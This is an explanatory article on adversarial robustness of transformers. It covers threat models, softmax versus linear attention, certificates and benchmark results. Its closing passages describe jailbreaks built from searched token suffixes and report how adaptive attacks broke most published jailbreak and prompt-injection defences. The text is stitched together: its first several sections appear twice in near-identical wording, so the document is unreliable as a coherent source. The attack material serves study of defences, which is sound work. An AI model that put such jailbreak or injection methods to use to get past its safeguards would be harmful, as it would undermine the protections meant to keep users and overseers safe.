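# Theoretical guarantees for the adversarial robustness of transformers

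## Attacks, attention and what counts as a guarantee

A transformer is a neural network that turns its input, such as a sentence or image, into a sequence of vectors and uses an operation called attention to let each vector draw information from the others. Large language models and many image classifiers are transformers. Like other neural networks, they make mistakes on inputs that someone has deliberately altered, often in ways too small for a person to notice. An adversarial perturbation is a change chosen, within stated limits, to make the model's output as bad as possible. A model is adversarially robust if no permitted perturbation makes it fail. An attack can show that a model is not robust, but proving that it is robust takes a mathematical argument, because a better attack might succeed where others have failed.

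For transformers such arguments are scarce. In April, Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* that guarantees for general transformers "remain an open problem". The only theory they found was for in-context learners (models that pick up a task from examples in their prompt) built from linear attention, a simplified form of standard attention. Their own theorem covers a small model with standard attention. In October, Kumano (2026) extended the in-context theory to many layers in *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures*, but still with linear attention. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026), also from October, covers practical changes to attention, such as flattening its weights, and reports that rigorous guarantees of improvement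 "have not yet been obtained". How open the problem looks depends a good deal on what counts as a guarantee, which in turn depends on the attack.

### What an attacker may do

A threat model states what an attacker may change, by how much, and with what knowledge. *SoK* (Li, Xie and Li, 2020) formally defines the most common version, in which the attacker knows the whole model, including its parameters, and may move an input x to any point within a distance ε of it. The number ε is the perturbation budget, and its meaning depends on the norm, the rule for measuring distance. The ℓ∞ norm counts only the largest change to any single coordinate, so a budget of 0.03 on pixels that run from 0 to 1 lets the attacker shift every pixel by up to 3% of the range. The ℓ2 norm is ordinary Euclidean length, and the ℓ1 norm adds up the sizes of the changes.

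The robust error of a classifier F is the probability, over inputs x with correct labels y, that some allowed perturbation δ makes it wrong:

robust error = P( there is a δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε and F(x + δ) ≠ y )

Robust accuracy is one minus robust error. Even a perfect learner may not reach zero robust error. If two inputs with different labels are less than 2ε apart, the point halfway between them is within ε of both, and any label the classifier gives that point is wrong for at least one of them. The robust Bayes error is the lowest robust error that any classifier could reach on a data distribution.

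The usual defence is adversarial training, which replaces each training example by the worst perturbed version of it that can be found. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote it as a problem with two nested parts:

minimise over θ: E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here θ stands for the model's weights, L for the loss (a measure of how wrong the output is) and E for the average over the data. The inner maximum is the attack and the outer minimum is the training. If the whole expression were near zero, that would be a guarantee, because the loss would be small for practically every example under every allowed perturbation. But nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for an ordinary deep network. Mądry and colleagues approximated it with projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly takes a step in the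 direction that raises the loss and moves back inside the budget if the step left it. From 100,000 random starting points, the method kept arriving at similar loss values, which is good evidence that it attacks well. As they acknowledged, this does not rule out an isolated point with a much higher loss. Their best classifier for CIFAR10, a standard set of small photographs, kept 46% accuracy under the strongest attacks they tried. That figure is only an upper limit on its robust accuracy, because a better attack could lower it.

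The work on transformers uses several threat models, and a result for one seldom carries over to another.

*Small changes to an image or a query.* This is the setting above. Zhang and colleagues let the attacker change every patch of an image by up to ε. In the in-context version, the prompt holds labelled examples, called demonstrations, followed by an unlabelled query whose label the model must predict. Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki (2025), in *Adversarially Pretrained Transformers May Be Universally Robust In-Context Learners*, leave the demonstrations clean and let the attacker change each coordinate of the query by up to ε.

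*Altered demonstrations.* In *Understanding In-Context Learning of Linear Models in Transformers Through an Adversarial Lens*, Anwar, von Oswald and colleagues (2024) study an attacker who leaves the query unchanged and replaces up to k demonstrations to force a particular output. Each replacement can differ from the original by any amount. They compare this attack to data poisoning and distinguish it from imperceptible perturbations.

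Many jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a language model to comply with harmful requests, append a string of tokens (roughly, words or parts of words) to the request. The attacker searches for the string that makes a harmful answer most likely. Because tokens are discrete, this search is slow, and the natural way to limit the attack is by the length of the string. *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks* (2025) measures attacks by this length.

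*Changes to embeddings.* A transformer represents each token as a vector, called its embedding. Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, study a form of training in which the attacker adds a vector of length at most ε to each embedding. The attacker can use gradient methods, so this training takes far less computation than searching over strings. But the perturbed vectors need not correspond to any text, and changing existing vectors can't lengthen the sequence as adding a token does. So it isn't obvious why training against changes to embeddings should protect against added tokens. Fu and Wang try to explain this for linear attention.

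### Softmax attention and linear attention

Attention computes a new vector for one position by combining information from all of them. The position at work supplies a query vector q (a different thing from the query in a prompt, though the two often coincide). Each token i supplies a key kᵢ and a value vᵢ. The attention score sᵢ is the product q·kᵢ divided by √d, where d is the length of the key vectors. In the standard form, from Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, the output for three tokens is

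softmax attention = (e^s₁·v₁ + e^s₂·v₂ + e^s₃·v₃) / (e^s₁ + e^s₂ + e^s₃)

The exponentials make every weight positive and the denominator makes the weights add up to one. Linear attention drops both and uses the scores as they stand, with a fixed division by the number of tokens:

linear attention = (s₁·v₁ + s₂·v₂ + s₃·v₃) / 3

For one-dimensional vectors, √d is 1, so a query q = 2 and keys 1, 0.5 and 0 give scores of 2, 1 and 0. Softmax turns these scores into weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. With values 1, −1 and 3, softmax attention outputs about 0.69, while linear attention outputs (2 − 1 + 0)/3, or about 0.33. Robustness depends on how each output responds when the inputs change, not on whether the two outputs agree.

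| Change | Scores | Softmax output | Linear output |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2, 1, 0 | 0.69 | 0.33 |
| Query doubled, from 2 to 4 | 4, 2, 0 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| Third key raised from 0 to 5 | 2, 1, 10 | 3.00 | 10.33 |
| Third key raised from 0 to 50 | 2, 1, 100 | 3.00 | 100.33 |

With the keys and values fixed, linear attention is a linear function of the query, so one can write down the worst perturbation within a given budget instead of searching for it. Most proofs about attacked queries start from this fact. Softmax attention is not linear in the query. As the third score in the example increases, the softmax output rises at a rate of 0.21 per unit at first, 0.62 when the score reaches 2, and about 0.001 when it reaches 10, whereas the linear output rises at a rate of 1 throughout.

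The last two rows show that the simplification removes a bound on the output. A softmax output is a weighted average of the values, so it always lies between the smallest and the largest, here −1 and 3, however extreme the keys become. (In more dimensions it lies in the convex hull of the value vectors, a fact that Boursier and Boyer (2025) use in *Softmax as Linear Attention in the Large-Prompt Regime* to control their estimates.) Because linear attention has no such bound, an attacker who can edit a key can do more damage to the simplified model than to the real one. If the attacker can edit the values as well, the softmax bounds move with them and give much less protection.

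Theorists know all this but use linear attention because its algebra is tractable. Boursier and Boyer call it a proxy and note that softmax attention performs significantly better in practice. *Softmax ≥ Linear* (2025) points out that softmax attention also remains the standard choice in language and vision models.

### From one attention layer to a working transformer

A transformer stacks many layers. In the design of Vaswani and colleagues, each layer first applies attention and then a small feed-forward network, which processes every position separately. The layer adds the result of each step to that step's input (a residual connection) and normalises the sum. Attention runs several times in parallel, in "heads" with different learned projections. The original model had six layers on its input side, with vectors of length 512 and eight heads. Stacking matters for robustness because each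 layer computes its queries, keys and values from the previous layer's output. A perturbation to the first layer's input therefore changes all the queries, keys and values in the second, and its effect can grow from layer to layer.

*Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) describes layer normalisation as replacing each entry x of a vector by (x − μ)/σ, where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the vector's entries, then multiplying by a learned scale and adding a learned shift. Dividing by σ can magnify small changes. The vector (1.00, 1.02) has mean 1.01 and standard deviation 0.01, so it becomes (−1, 1) before the learned scale and shift. Raising the first entry by 0.04 changes this result to (1, −1). Implementations usually add a small constant to the variance, which limits the effect but doesn't remove it. The linear models in the robustness theorems omit both layer normalisation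 and the feed-forward networks.

In-context learning means solving a new task from demonstrations in the prompt, without changing the model's weights. Theorists usually study it on synthetic tasks. Anwar and colleagues, for example, draw a random weight vector w for every task, label each input x with the product w·x, and train the model on many such tasks, so that it has to infer w from each prompt. One layer of linear attention can predict the label of a new input. If the demonstrations' inputs act as keys, their labels as values and the new input as the query vector, the three-token calculation above gives a prediction in which each known label is weighted in proportion to how well its input lines up with the new one. Earlier work had shown that a trained layer of this kind in effect takes one step of gradient descent on the demonstrations. Kumano's deeper model repeats such layers and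 keeps the residual connections.

### Four things "guarantee" can mean

Some guarantees are theorems about training. They assume a data distribution, an architecture and a training objective, and bound the trained model's robust error. In Kumano's result, for example, the data for each task form two Gaussian clusters, one per label, and a deep enough linear transformer adversarially trained on many such tasks approaches the robust Bayes error on unseen ones. This is the most ambitious kind of guarantee because it explains where robustness comes from and covers new inputs. But it covers only the assumed distribution, and photographs and English text are not distributed this way. Kumano's main result also concerns the weights that minimise the adversarial loss, which training may not reach, and the proof that gradient-based training finds suitable weights covers only a two-layer architecture.

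Other guarantees bound an architecture's sensitivity at every input. They use the Lipschitz constant, the largest ratio of output change to input change, which is global if it holds over all inputs and local if it holds near a particular input. Robustness also depends on the margin, which is how far the score of the correct answer exceeds that of the best wrong answer. If each class score has Lipschitz constant K, a perturbation of size ε can shrink the margin by at most 2Kε, so any input with a larger margin stays correctly classified. A small constant does not guarantee large margins or correct answers, since a model that gives the same output for every input has a Lipschitz constant of zero. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) write in *Position* that methods based on global constants are fast but often certify smaller perturbations than the noise-based method described below.

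A certificate is a much narrower guarantee, a proof that no perturbation within the budget changes one trained model's output on one input. Li and colleagues frame the task as finding the smallest margin anywhere within distance ε of the input; if that margin is positive, the input is certified. Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly and that have a certificate. Solving the problem exactly is NP-complete (in the worst case, every known method becomes impractically slow as the problem grows), so for larger networks the software computes a lower bound on the margin instead. If that bound is negative, the input may be vulnerable or the bound may just be too loose. Cullen and colleagues also object that a certificate shows that the output is stable, not that it is right, so an input that an attacker has already altered can have a valid certificate for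 the wrong answer. I think this objection is correct as far as it goes.

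## Attacks, attention and what counts as a guarantee

A transformer is a neural network that turns its input, such as a sentence or an image, into a sequence of vectors and uses an operation called attention to update each vector with information from the others. Large language models are transformers, and so are many image classifiers. Like other neural networks, they make mistakes on inputs that someone has deliberately altered, often by changes too small for a person to notice. An adversarial perturbation is a change of this kind, chosen to cause the worst possible output within stated limits. A model is adversarially robust if no permitted perturbation makes it fail. A successful attack shows that a model is not robust, but showing that it is robust takes a mathematical argument, because a better attack may exist even when the ones tried have failed.

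Such arguments are scarce for transformers. In a review of the field in April, Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026) wrote that guarantees for general transformers "remain an open problem" (*Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers*). The theory they found dealt only with in-context learners (models that pick up a task from examples in their prompt) built from linear attention, a simplified form of standard attention. Their own theorem covers a small model with standard attention. In October, *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (Kumano, 2026) extended the theory to many layers, but still with linear attention. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026), also from October, covers practical changes to attention, such as flattening its weights, and reports that rigorous guarantees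 of improvement "have not yet been obtained". How open the problem looks depends a good deal on what counts as a guarantee, which in turn depends on the attack.

### What an attacker may do

A threat model specifies what an attacker knows, what they may change and by how much. *SoK* (Li, Xie and Li, 2020) formally defines the most common version, in which the attacker knows the whole model, including its parameters, and may move an input x to any point within a distance ε of it. The number ε is called the perturbation budget, and its meaning depends on the norm, the rule for measuring distance. The ℓ∞ norm measures the largest change to any single coordinate, so a budget of 0.03 on pixel values from 0 to 1 lets the attacker shift every pixel at once by up to 3% of the range. The ℓ2 norm is ordinary Euclidean length, and the ℓ1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes.

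The robust error of a classifier F is the probability, over inputs x with correct labels y, that some allowed perturbation δ makes it wrong:

robust error = P( there is a δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε and F(x + δ) ≠ y )

Robust accuracy is one minus robust error. Even a perfect learner may be unable to reduce robust error to zero. If two inputs with different labels are less than 2ε apart, an attacker can move either one to their midpoint, and any label the classifier gives that point is wrong for one of them. The robust Bayes error is the lowest robust error that any classifier could achieve on a data distribution.

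The usual defence is adversarial training, which replaces each training example with the worst perturbed version of it that the trainer can find. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote it as a problem with two nested parts:

minimise over θ: E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

θ stands for the model's weights, L for the loss (a measure of how wrong the output is) and E for the average over the data. The inner maximum is the attack and the outer minimum is the training. If the expression were near zero, the loss would be small for practically every example under every allowed perturbation, which would be a guarantee. But nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for an ordinary deep network. Mądry and colleagues approximated it with projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly takes a step in the direction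 that raises the loss and moves back inside the budget if the step left it. PGD reached similar loss values from 100,000 random starting points, which is good evidence that it is a strong attack. As they acknowledged, this does not rule out an isolated point with a much higher loss. Their best classifier for CIFAR10, a standard set of small photographs, kept 46% accuracy under the strongest attacks they tried. That figure is an upper limit on its robust accuracy, and a better attack could lower it.

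Work on transformers uses several threat models, and a result for one seldom carries over to another. In one, the attacker makes small changes to an image or a query. Zhang and colleagues let the attacker move every patch of an image by up to ε. In in-context learning, the prompt contains labelled examples, called demonstrations, followed by an unlabelled input, the query, whose label the model must predict. *Adversarially Pretrained Transformers May Be Universally Robust In-Context Learners* (Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki, 2025) leaves the demonstrations clean and lets the attacker change each coordinate of the query by at most ε.

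In *Understanding In-Context Learning of Linear Models in Transformers Through an Adversarial Lens*, Anwar, von Oswald and colleagues (2024) study an attacker who leaves the query clean but can change up to k demonstrations, each by any amount, to force a particular output. They group this attack with data poisoning rather than with imperceptible perturbations.

Many jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to comply with harmful requests, append a string of tokens (roughly words or parts of words) to the request. The attacker searches for the string that makes a harmful answer most likely. The search is slow because tokens are discrete. The natural limit to set on the attacker is the length of the string, and *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks* (2025) measures attacks by this length.

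A transformer turns each token into a vector, its embedding, which an attacker with access to the model can perturb directly. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (Fu and Wang, 2026) studies a form of training that adds an adversarial vector of length at most ε to each embedding. Gradient methods can find these vectors, so the training takes far less computation than a search over strings. But the perturbed embeddings need not correspond to any text, and perturbing them can't lengthen the sequence the way adding tokens does. So it isn't obvious why this training should protect against added tokens. Fu and Wang try to explain this for linear attention.

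### Softmax attention and linear attention

Attention computes a new vector for one position by combining information from all of them. The position at work supplies a query vector q (a different thing from the query in a prompt, though the two often coincide). Each token i supplies a key kᵢ and a value vᵢ. The attention score sᵢ is the product q·kᵢ divided by √d, where d is the length of the key vectors. In the standard form, from Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, the output for three tokens is

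softmax attention = (exp(s₁)·v₁ + exp(s₂)·v₂ + exp(s₃)·v₃) / (exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + exp(s₃))

The exponentials make every weight positive and the denominator makes the weights add up to one. Linear attention drops both and uses the scores as they stand, with a fixed division by the number of tokens:

linear attention = (s₁·v₁ + s₂·v₂ + s₃·v₃) / 3

In a one-dimensional example, where √d is 1, let q = 2, with keys 1, 0.5 and 0 and values 1, −1 and 3. The scores are 2, 1 and 0. Softmax turns them into weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and the output is 0.69. Linear attention gives (2 − 1 + 0)/3, or 0.33. The two outputs need not agree, since robustness depends on how each one changes when the query, keys or values change.

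| Change | Scores | Softmax output | Linear output |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2, 1, 0 | 0.69 | 0.33 |
| Query goes from 2 to 4 | 4, 2, 0 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| Third key goes from 0 to 5 | 2, 1, 10 | 3.00 | 10.33 |
| Third key goes from 0 to 50 | 2, 1, 100 | 3.00 | 100.33 |

With the keys and values fixed, linear attention is a linear function of the query, so one can calculate the worst perturbation within a budget directly instead of searching for it. Softmax attention is not linear in the query, and the effect of a perturbation depends on the current scores. As the third score in the example increases, the output rises at a rate of 0.21 per unit at the start, 0.62 when the score reaches 2, and about 0.001 when it reaches 10. In linear attention the rate is always 1.

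The last two rows show that the simplification to linear attention removes a protection. A softmax output is a weighted average of the values, so it stays between the smallest and the largest of them, here −1 and 3, however extreme the keys become. In more dimensions, it lies in the convex hull of the value vectors. *Softmax as Linear Attention in the Large-Prompt Regime* (Boursier and Boyer, 2025) uses this fact to control its own estimates. Linear attention has no such bounds, so an attacker who can edit a single key can push its output as far as they like. If the attacker can also edit the values, the softmax bounds move with them and protect much less.

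Theorists use linear attention because its algebra is tractable. Boursier and Boyer describe it as a proxy and note that softmax attention performs significantly better in practice. Softmax also remains the standard choice in language and vision models (*Softmax ≥ Linear*, 2025).

### From one attention layer to a working transformer

A transformer stacks many layers. In the design of Vaswani and colleagues, each layer applies attention and then a small feed-forward network, which processes every position separately. The layer adds the result of each step to that step's input (a residual connection) and normalises the sum. Attention runs several times in parallel, in "heads" with different learned projections. The original model had six such layers on its input side, with vectors of length 512 and eight heads. Stacking matters for robustness because each layer's output supplies the queries,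 keys and values of the next. A perturbation to the input can therefore change all the queries, keys and values in the second layer, and its effect can grow from layer to layer.

Layer normalisation rescales each vector using the mean μ and standard deviation σ of its own entries. It replaces each entry x by (x − μ)/σ, then multiplies by a learned scale and adds a learned shift (*Deep Learning for Physicists*, 2026). Dividing by σ can magnify small changes. For example, the vector (1.00, 1.02) has mean 1.01 and standard deviation 0.01, so it becomes (−1, 1) before the learned scale and shift. Raising the first entry by 0.04 changes this to (1, −1). Implementations usually add a small constant to the variance, which limits the effect but doesn't remove it. The linear models in the robustness theorems omit both layer normalisation and the feed-forward networks.

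In-context learning means solving a new task from demonstrations in the prompt, without changing the model's weights. Theorists usually study it on synthetic tasks. Anwar and colleagues, for example, draw a random weight vector w for every task, label each input x with the product w·x, and train the model on many such tasks, so that the model must infer the relationship from each prompt. One layer of linear attention can predict the label of a new input using the three-token calculation above, with the demonstrations' inputs as keys, their labels as values and the new input as the query. It weights each known label in proportion to how well its input aligns with the new one. Anwar and colleagues build on earlier work showing that a trained layer of this kind in effect takes one step of gradient descent on the demonstrations. Kumano's deeper model repeats such layers and keeps the residual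 connections.

### Four things "guarantee" can mean

Some guarantees are theorems about training. Given a data distribution, an architecture and a training objective, they bound the robust error of the trained model. In Kumano's result, the data for each task come from two Gaussian clusters, one for each label. After adversarial training across many such tasks, a deep enough linear transformer approaches the robust Bayes error on unseen tasks. This is the most ambitious kind of guarantee because it explains where robustness comes from and covers new inputs. However, it does not cover data from other distributions, such as photographs or English text. Kumano's main result also concerns the weights that minimise the adversarial loss, while the proof that an idealised form of gradient descent reaches an optimal predictor applies to a two-layer architecture.

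Other guarantees bound an architecture's sensitivity at every input. They rely on the Lipschitz constant, the largest ratio of output change to input change, which is global if it holds over all inputs and local if it holds near one. Proving robustness also requires the margin, which is how far the score of the correct answer exceeds that of the best wrong answer. If the constant is K for each class score, a perturbation of size ε can shrink the margin by at most 2Kε, so any input with a larger margin is safe from perturbations of that size. A small constant does not ensure large margins or correct answers, since a model that gives the same output for every input has a Lipschitz constant of zero. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) write in *Position* that methods based on global constants are fast but often certify smaller perturbations than methods based on random noise.

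A certificate is a proof, for one trained model and one input only, that no perturbation within the budget changes the output. Li and colleagues frame the task as finding the smallest margin within distance ε of the input; if that margin is positive, the input is certified. Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly and that have a certificate at the stated budget. Finding the smallest margin exactly is NP-complete (every known method can take impossibly long as networks grow), so for larger networks the software computes a lower bound on the margin instead. A negative bound leaves it unclear whether the input is vulnerable or the bound is too loose. Cullen and colleagues also object that a certificate shows that an output is stable, not that it is correct, so an input that an attacker has already altered can have a valid certificate for the wrong answer.

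Randomised models allow a different sort of certificate. The model classifies many copies of the input, each with random noise added, and the most common answer becomes the output. If that answer leads by enough, no small perturbation can change it. The argument uses only the votes and not the network's internals, so it works for almost any architecture. But a finite number of votes only estimates the true lead, so the procedure will occasionally certify an input that is not robust, with a probability that the user sets in advance, such as 0.1%. The certificate applies to the voting procedure, which requires many runs of the model per input, and not to a single run of the model. In its standard form, it covers perturbations added to an input of fixed size, but not tokens appended to a prompt.

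## Experiments that attack and defend full transformers

Most of what researchers know about the robustness of full-sized transformers comes from attacking them. An attack checks only some of the perturbations within the budget, so

accuracy under a given attack ≥ true robust accuracy

Every measured "robust accuracy" is an upper bound, because an untried attack might fool the model on more images. The usual test is AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks, and an image counts as robust only if the model classifies it correctly under all four. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) list results for four adversarially trained models on 1,000 photographs from ImageNet, a large collection with 1,000 categories. The attacker could shift each pixel by 4/255, about 1.6% of its range. A vision transformer called ViT-B/16 classified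 522 photographs correctly under 100 steps of PGD but only 497 under AutoAttack, so at least 25 of the photographs that survived PGD were not robust. For the other three models, the number classified correctly was 16 to 43 lower under AutoAttack than under PGD.

The gap can be far larger when a defence interferes with the attack. Suppose a classifier rounds every pixel to the nearest tenth before processing the image. Almost any tiny change to a pixel then leaves the output unchanged, so the gradient is zero and PGD has no direction to step in. The classifier's mistakes remain, and an attacker can look for them by computing gradients as if the rounding step were absent. In 2018 Athalye, Carlini and Wagner named this effect "obfuscated gradients" and found it in seven of nine recently published defences. With attacks adapted to each defence, they broke six of the seven completely and the other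 in part. Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training did not depend on the effect.

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) note in *The Attacker Moves Second* that variants of simple, known attacks still regularly break defences from leading conferences, and that defences against other threats, such as poisoned training data, have failed in the same way. This record is the main practical argument for proofs, since a valid proof also covers attacks that nobody has invented yet.

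### Adversarially trained vision transformers

A vision transformer (ViT) cuts an image into square patches and treats each patch as a token. In a name like ViT-g/14, the letter stands for the model's size (here "giant") and the number is the patch width in pixels.

The highest published robust accuracy on ImageNet appears to be 71.0%, from a billion-parameter ViT-g/14 that Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) trained for *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*. They used more than a billion captioned images from the web. Full-strength adversarial training on that many images would have taken about 20 times as much compute, so they did most of the training with a weak attack on images shrunk to 84 pixels across, then finished with a short period at full resolution with a stronger attack. The previous best model had reached 59.6%. Although the training used only ℓ∞ perturbations, the model also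 kept 70.4% accuracy against ℓ2 perturbations of size 2 and 46.7% against ℓ1 perturbations of size 75. In June 2026, *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* still used models from this family as robust image encoders.

For the smaller CIFAR datasets, *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025) reports the best transformer results in the table below. WideResNets are convolutional networks, which combine information from small neighbourhoods of pixels instead of using attention. The title refers to beating an earlier CIFAR-10 record of 71.07%. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, analysed the models on RobustBench, the main public leaderboard, where the best WideResNets are now slightly ahead again. All the figures are for AutoAttack.

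| Dataset and budget | Model | Type | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, ℓ∞, 4/255 | ViT-g/14 (Wang and colleagues) | transformer | 83.9% | 71.0% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞, 4/255 | Swin-L, top of RobustBench | transformer | 78.8% | 62.1% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 8/255 | ViT-L/2 (Wu and colleagues) | transformer | 95.8% | 75.0% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 8/255 | WideResNet-94-16 | convolutional | 93.6% | 75.3% |
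| CIFAR-10, ℓ2, 0.5 | ViT-L/2 (Wu and colleagues) | transformer | 97.0% | 86.1% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2, 0.5 | WideResNet-70-16 | convolutional | 95.5% | 87.3% |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞, 8/255 | ViT-L/2 (Wu and colleagues) | transformer | 82.5% | 44.1% |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞, 8/255 | WideResNet-70-16 | convolutional | 75.1% | 44.8% |

The 0.3-point gap on CIFAR-10 under the ℓ∞ budget is about 30 images out of 10,000, too few to rank the two designs. The transformers' lead in clean accuracy is clearer, especially on CIFAR-100.

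These figures concern small changes to ordinary photographs and are weak evidence about other inputs. Reznik and colleagues used an image generator to produce pictures on which pairs of robust models disagreed, then asked 60 people to choose between the two models' labels. On pictures generated to make a given model disagree with another, that model matched a person's choice about half the time, no better than chance. The majority of the other participants matched that person's choice 85–87% of the time.

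Early claims that attention makes transformers more robust relied on comparisons between models with different training recipes. In 2021, Bai and colleagues trained a small transformer (DeiT-S) and a convolutional network of similar capacity (ResNet-50) with the same optimiser, schedule and data augmentation. According to the summary in *In Context Learning with Vision Transformers* (2025), the two were about equally robust to PGD and AutoAttack, but the transformer did better on unusual or stylised images.

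Later comparisons reach different results, largely depending on scale. In *EasyRobust* (2025), an adversarially trained ViT-S/16 beat a ResNet-50 of similar size by 4.3 points of robust accuracy and 1.3 points of clean accuracy. But ResNet-50 is an old design. Wang and colleagues compared transformers with ConvNeXt, a convolutional design from 2022, using the same two-stage recipe for both. With ImageNet alone, ConvNeXt led by 54.2% to 52.5% in accuracy under 20-step PGD. With larger versions of both models and 400 million extra images, the transformer led by 62.2% to 58.5%. The larger transformer has about 50% more parameters than the larger ConvNeXt, which may account for some of its lead. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) tested 40 smaller pretrained models, of up to 90 million parameters, after adversarial fine-tuning on six small datasets. A convolutional network performed best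 on all six.

Even "trained alike" is hard to define. Wu and colleagues found that replacing the SGD optimiser with Lion, a newer one, barely changed a WideResNet's robust accuracy (67.3% to 67.4%) but raised a ViT-B/2's clean accuracy from 75% to 94%. A comparison that used SGD for both would have made the transformer look much worse for reasons unrelated to robustness. On this evidence, attention has no consistent advantage over convolution, so a theory of robust transformers doesn't need to predict one.

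### Training attention to be less sensitive

Adversarial training is expensive because every training step includes an attack. Bouri, Erradi and Saoud (2026), in *ART*, penalise the sensitivity of attention directly and leave the attack out. For each entry k of an attention layer's output Z and each entry j of its input X, their method computes a number Aₖⱼ that bounds how fast the output entry can change as the input entry changes. It follows that

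|Zₖ(X + δ) − Zₖ(X)| ≤ Σⱼ Aₖⱼ·|δⱼ|

For example, if an output entry depends on two inputs with bounds of 0.5 and 0.1, moving each input by 0.02 changes the output by at most 0.012. The training loss is a weighted sum of the ordinary classification loss and the total of these bounds across the layers. Training on images took 1.25 times as long as standard training. On text, an epoch (one pass through the data) took 4.5 minutes, compared with 46 minutes for adversarial training with PGD.

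The text experiments tested BERT, a small language model, against automated attacks that alter or replace words. The image experiments limited perturbations to 8/255 in the ℓ∞ norm. The FGSM attack takes one gradient step, and PGD-2 takes two.

| Model and task | Test | Plain model | With ART |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, film reviews (IMDB) | Clean | 92.1% | 91.9% |
| | TextFooler | 10.3% | 85.3% |
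| | BERT-Attack | 5.8% | 72.9% |
| | TextBugger | 5.3% | 78.3% |
| BERT, question answering (QNLI) | Clean | 90.6% | 90.7% |
| | TextFooler | 5.8% | 64.5% |
| ViT-S, CIFAR-10 | Clean | 87.1% | 85.1% |
| | FGSM | 45.6% | 51.2% |
| | PGD-2 | 22.4% | 48.3% |
| ViT-S, CIFAR-100 | Clean | 63.5% | 62.2% |
| | FGSM | 19.8% | 25.5% |
| | PGD-2 | 7.0% | 26.3% |

The gains on text are large, and clean accuracy hardly changes. The image results are much weaker evidence because two-step PGD is a very mild test. The 48.3% is therefore a loose upper bound on robust accuracy, and it is already far below the 75.0% that Wu and colleagues' larger transformer kept under AutoAttack at the same perturbation budget. On CIFAR-100, the two-step attack reduced the ART model's accuracy slightly less than the one-step attack did. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner listed that pattern among the warning signs of obfuscated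 gradients, though here it may only mean that the two steps were too short to use the whole budget. Evaluating the model with AutoAttack would be the obvious way to check whether its gradients are obfuscated.

The abstract of *ART* also describes clean accuracy as maintained or improved, but it fell by up to six points in four of the nine image comparisons with a plain transformer. In another comparison, on CIFAR-100, it rose by 21 points. A penalty on sensitivity would not normally raise accuracy that much, so the two models may have differed in some other way.

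The inequality holds for any attack, but it covers only one attention layer. To certify a prediction, one has to carry the bound through every layer to the final scores and compare it with the margin, so a small total during training isn't enough.

### Why text is harder

For images, a norm ball is a crude but workable definition of the allowed changes. If no pixel changes by more than 4/255, a person will almost always give the picture the same label, so a model that changes its answer has made a mistake. Text has no equivalent, because the number of changed words is a poor guide to whether the right answer has changed. Adding "not" to a review can reverse its meaning, while a complete paraphrase can preserve it.

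Bouri and colleagues use a common substitute. Each word has a list of words with nearby embeddings, and the attacker may replace any word with one from its list. With four alternatives per word, a 20-word sentence has 5²⁰ variants, about 95 trillion. A set this large is hard to check, but the harder problem is whether it contains the right sentences. Words with opposite meanings often appear in similar contexts and can have similar embeddings, so the list may allow "good" to become "bad". The set also leaves out most of what a real attacker could do, including inserting words, reordering them or rewriting the sentence.

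Errors are harder to define for a general-purpose language model than for an image classifier. *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* (2026), a position paper, points out that a general-purpose model has no single well-defined task to secure. An image classifier's output can be checked against the correct label, but deciding whether a jailbreak has succeeded means judging whether a free-form answer is harmful. The attacker also doesn't have to preserve the meaning of the original request. The paper argues that these problems are less clearly defined, harder to solve and harder to evaluate than the image problems, on which progress was already slow.

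Adaptive testing supports this. Nasr and colleagues tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections (instructions planted in material that a model reads, in order to redirect it). The defences ranged from extra instructions in the prompt to further training on known attacks, and most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. When Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to each defence and used more computation, they succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. Against two defences that rely on prompt wording, the success rate was as low as 1% with a benchmark's fixed attacks and above 95% with the adapted ones. In a competition with over 500 participants, human attackers succeeded in every scenario, including ones where the fixed attacks never did.

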